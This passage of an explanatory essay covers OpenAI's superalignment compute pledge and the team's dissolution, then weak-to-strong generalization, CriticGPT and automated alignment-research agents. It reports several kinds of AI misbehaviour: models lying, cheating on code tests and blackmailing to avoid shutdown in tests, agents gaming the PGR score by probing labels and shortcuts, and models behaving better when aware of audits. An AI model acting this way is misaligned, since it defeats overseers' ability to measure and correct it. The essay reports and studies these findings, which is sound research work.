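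Others who had left by August 2024 included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, according to Fortune (2024). Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team that prepared for the risks of AGI, testified in 2026 that OpenAI dissolved that team too at the end of 2024. She left because she saw no other role there that would let her focus on that work. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without it.

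### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

The public documents show what OpenAI promised but not how much computing power it allocated. In the summer of 2024, five senators asked Altman, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate, what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, and what the percentage was if it was not doing so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% to, in NDTV's words, "safety-related research over multiple years".

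"Safety-related research" is a broader category than the problem OpenAI had named in July 2023. Leike had told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks and monitoring ChatGPT for abuse were important but belonged to other teams. OpenAI could count both as safety-related research. Spreading the compute over several years would also let OpenAI make up an early shortfall later.

Leike is the main witness who has spoken under his own name. Besides his posts in 2024, he talked to Farrow and Marantz, whose article Mowshowitz quoted at length in *OpenAI #16*. He told them the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". They also reported that when he complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

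About six anonymous sources familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller allocation through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati and others helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

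Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, so the two reports may not be fully independent. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared for their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Leike had told Wiblin he was happy that OpenAI was willing to speak openly about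 the risks, but employees who left under these agreements could not speak openly about OpenAI without risking their equity.

Taken together, this is strong evidence that the team got far less than 20%. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because 1% or 2% in the first year fits the last column of the table. Murati's reported remark that the commitment was unrealistic counts against that charitable reading, because she would have had no reason to say so if OpenAI had planned to supply most of the compute in the fourth year.

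The refused requests are also evidence against Leike's expectation that a good plan would get more compute. OpenAI's leaders may have thought the team's plans were not good enough, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after the board fired Altman, but one said it had existed from the start. Leike recorded the interview about two weeks after the announcement, so he may not yet have had reason to doubt the pledge.

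### Criticism in hindsight

Mowshowitz headed his 2026 account of these events "Superalignment Was Always Fake". He was angriest that OpenAI had proposed the pledge itself, let people act on it, and then told them it had never been realistic. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research before he settled on an in-house team in the spring of 2023. They also reported that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike's remark about retention suggests that the promise helped OpenAI even before the company delivered on it, by giving safety researchers a reason to stay.

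"Always fake" goes further than the evidence. OpenAI employed about 25 people on the team, and they published research. The reports do not show what Altman intended in July 2023. A more modest criticism is that the plan required OpenAI to give up compute it wanted for products, and nothing forced it to. Its leaders were already refusing requests for much less compute than they had promised, which supports Mowshowitz's earlier doubt that a company would have enough incentive to move compute to alignment.

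The interview has also drawn criticism. A forum reader had asked beforehand whether Wiblin would be a critical interviewer. Wiblin rightly asked Leike about commercial pressure and internal politics, and whether OpenAI's decision to connect GPT-4 to outside services, days after Leike had publicly urged caution, reflected a disagreement inside the company. But he did little to challenge Leike's answers about OpenAI. After Leike explained the pledge, Wiblin asked whether the team could get more compute once it had used up the 20%, assuming that it would receive the 20%. After Leike said the board could refuse a deployment, Wiblin moved on to whether a model might escape from the lab.

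Wiblin was also helping Leike recruit. He invited Leike to pitch the team's jobs and said he hoped the interview would bring "lots of great applications". This fit the work of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and Wiblin told listeners that his opinions were his own. But anyone considering those jobs needed to know how secure the team's compute was, and the interview gave them only Leike's confidence. In 2024 there was a related dispute over whether 80,000 Hours should keep OpenAI's vacancies on its job board. It continued to list roles that worked directly on safety or security.

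### Whether to do safety work inside AI companies

Later in May 2024, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company that former OpenAI employees had founded after their own disputes with Altman. He had named it in the interview as a good place for alignment research. He left OpenAI because of its priorities but evidently still thought an AI company was the right place for his work.

His argument about access is still good, because the companies that train the most capable models can study them first. But they can afford to train those models because they sell products. Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise the money for safe and powerful AI, and Sutskever told the court, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." Safety researchers who join a company for its computers therefore compete for them with the products that pay for them. Leike's team lost that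 competition at OpenAI. No one in the interview asked what would protect such a team if its allies lost power.

Leike told Wiblin that researchers outside the companies could make good progress in studying the internals of smaller or openly available models. He also wanted more people to measure dangerous abilities, such as a model's capacity to escape. He thought talented people who could not join his team should also consider universities.

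## What AI-run alignment research has shown since December 2023

Five months before OpenAI dissolved Leike's team, the team published the study of generalization he had promised in the interview. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) measured how well a strong model performs when it learns from a weaker model's labels. People did this research, but in 2026 Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents and scored them with the same measure.

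### Weak supervisors and strong students

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers, and then a larger one, the student, on the small model's labels. To find out what the larger model could have achieved with a perfect teacher, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on the correct answers. They called their measure performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

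Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75%, and the copy with the perfect teacher 90%. The student's PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5, meaning it recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the copy with the perfect teacher.

Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better than simply copy its supervisor's mistakes, because pretraining already gives it a lot of information about most tasks and the labels mainly have to show it which task to perform. Leike had given 80,000 Hours a similar reason for optimism about language models.

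In nearly every setting the student beat its supervisor, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On 22 language benchmarks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size. Students did worst on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of that gap and almost never more than 20%. RLHF relies on a reward model to make this prediction, so the result supports Leike's claim that RLHF would not scale without further work.

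Simple changes to the training helped, though no method worked in every setting. On the language benchmarks, the researchers added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the ChatGPT task, they first trained the student on the text of the answers without the human preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

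The team also tried a small version of bootstrapping. On chess, it passed the labels up through two models of intermediate size, and the largest student did better than when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor. This is mild evidence against Mowshowitz's comparison with a game of telephone, since a chain of models doesn't have to lose information at every step. But bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the ChatGPT task. The models also only passed on labels, whereas Leike's plan requires each model to invent a way to align the next one.

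Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so they could easily learn human errors along with human intentions. To test an extreme case, the researchers put the weak model's label in every prompt, so that the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence term. The students had also been pretrained on plenty of human-level work, whereas nobody can supply a superhuman model with examples of superhuman work. And researchers can calculate PGR only when they know the right answers.

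The study did not test the objections about deception or timing. According to an appendix, the plan assumed, among other things, that models would not be deceptively aligned right after pretraining, and that somewhat superhuman models would exist for long enough to finish the research before they caused a catastrophe. Burns and colleagues thought these assumptions might not hold.

### AI critics for code

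Leike's main example of a task people could not supervise alone was finding bugs in AI-written code. After he left, members of the team's scalable oversight group published a test of it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write better critiques.

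CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's to the human's 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a human reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers working without the critic lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three quarters of its reports did not reveal a serious problem.

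CriticGPT's main weakness was false reports. It invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would work best for training. Contractors who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports.

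This is better evidence for Leike's answer on evaluation than the team's earlier work on summaries, because people struggle to find bugs. But most of the code samples were short, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread across many lines. They also never trained a coding model on the improved feedback to see whether it wrote better code. A critic that repeatedly made the same mistake could make the feedback worse. The contractors hid their bugs deliberately, but the critic had no incentive to withhold what it found, so the study doesn't show what a deceptive assistant would do.

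### Why Leike became more optimistic

By early 2025, Leike, then at Anthropic, had grown nervous enough about alignment to write an internal memo. AI companies were relying more on reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models lied or cheated on tests of their code. Most would also blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. By January 2026, he thought the memo no longer held up well, and he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever before.

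He based this largely on automated audits. One AI puts the model being tested in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges what it does. Anthropic's models did much better on these audits in November 2025 than in May, which Leike credited to fairly simple additions to their training data. He called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

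Mowshowitz had objected in 2023 to using the next model as a guide to superintelligence, and the same objection applies to the audits. Leike accepted that his team was still working "on easy mode" because people could understand what the models produced. A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being audited. Anthropic found that one dataset had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. After researchers removed the dataset, the model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess was that awareness explained only a small part of the improvement. This is some evidence against the deception objection, though it depends on the researchers' ability to detect awareness from the model's internals.

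Leike's prediction that AI would take over the research task by task was proving accurate so far. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and reading most of the transcripts. Claude models since 3.7 Sonnet had also passed the interview in which the team asks job candidates to brainstorm research ideas. In an informal poll, managers on Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

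Others at Anthropic were more guarded. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal document that Leike had commented on, agreed that most current models were pretty well aligned but argued that the hard part of alignment was still unsolved.

### AI agents work on the same problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study co-written by Leike that came closer to the plan he had described in 2023. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared results and code. A remote server held the correct answers and scored each set of predictions they submitted by performance gap recovered (PGR).

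They worked with two small open models and started with predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

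The comparison favored the agents. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked for 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also improving existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that unlimited submissions made the test set more like a tuning set. The study is therefore good evidence that cheap machine time can replace scarce human time on this problem, but weaker evidence that an agent is a better researcher than a person.

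Some of the winning methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the weak model had labeled most confidently, then on all of them more slowly, and scored 0.68. Wen and colleagues found some other ideas "alien" but could still understand them. Checking the methods took them far less time than devising them would have, as Leike had said of evaluation. They expected checking to become harder if developers kept rewarding agents only for their scores.

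The agents also cheated. On a math task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs against tests and used the results. Others found the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found more. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The agents were pursuing a score by whatever means worked, which was Leike's original complaint about training a model on what reviewers can catch. Nothing suggests that they had hidden aims.

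The agents' methods did not always work on new tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about double the human result on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the coding results worse. The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identified it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspected they had drawn out the larger model's knowledge badly, and they tested only one idea, so the failure doesn't rule out the others. But a method that works only on the models an agent used to develop it would be little help in aligning a new one.

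### Why a score makes research easier to delegate

Anthropic had chosen this problem because it has an objective score, and did not take the result to mean that its models were now general-purpose alignment scientists. A score lets agents make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas. As an invented example, suppose one idea in 500 is good. Agents can test all 500 and keep the best if a computer can score them, but if a person needs two hours to assess each one, the same search takes 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

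Researchers who disagree about a training method can also settle the argument by running it again and comparing scores. Leike's fuzzy tasks have no equivalent test. Someone also has to decide what the score should measure, and Anthropic concluded that evaluation could now become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

Anthropic suggested a way to move from problems that can be scored to ones whose answers are disputed. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked in many domains, researchers could use those methods to train other agents to judge work that people find hard to assess. This would be a version of Leike's bootstrapping, but it needs methods that transfer much more reliably than the ones in this study.

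Anthropic's next experiment again used problems whose solutions could be scored. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for known failures, such as deception, flattery and jailbreaks. This is closer to what alignment researchers do for real products. But a benchmark for a known failure cannot show whether agents would notice a new failure, the threat that most worried Mowshowitz.

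### Choosing experiments and doing whole projects

By October 2026 models were becoming very good at choosing experiments, at least when someone else had chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight machine learning tasks, including making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

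Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Frontier models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results was doubling only about every 15 months.

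Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either, so originality did not distinguish the models from the experts on these tasks. The experts were better at judging whether a result was significant. They measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while the Claude model in the comparison rarely repeated an experiment.

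Every task had a quick, reliable score. When the researchers withheld it on four tasks, efficiency fell by about half for both models they tested, but the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. That suggests models lose some of their advantage when they have to work out for themselves what counts as progress, as alignment researchers often do.

The result also strengthens the objection about timing, since better experiments speed up all AI research. As a rough exercise, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They did not present this as a forecast, because it assumes the same trend holds in research at AI companies.

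Models still struggled with whole projects. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested models on its own work, including planning research projects. Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

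They also preferred their own output to better human work. This may matter more for Leike's plan than the average scores do, because having more copies replicate the work would not catch an error they all share.

The two findings are compatible because Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a problem and a score, while Epoch's tasks left more of the judgment to the model. Neither test measured trustworthiness, which Leike had made a condition for using the results.

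### Low risk, mainly because of limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to low, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with it, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

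This is a problem for a plan that depends on more capable models, because AI's limited ability will no longer protect people as AI gets better at research. It also limits what Leike's audits can establish. Anthropic's models may well have become better aligned during 2025, but METR's reviewers did not think the company's evidence could rule out the kind of failure Wiblin asked about in 2023.

The review was a modest version of the outside scrutiny that Leike had said success would require. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

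METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen that evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.
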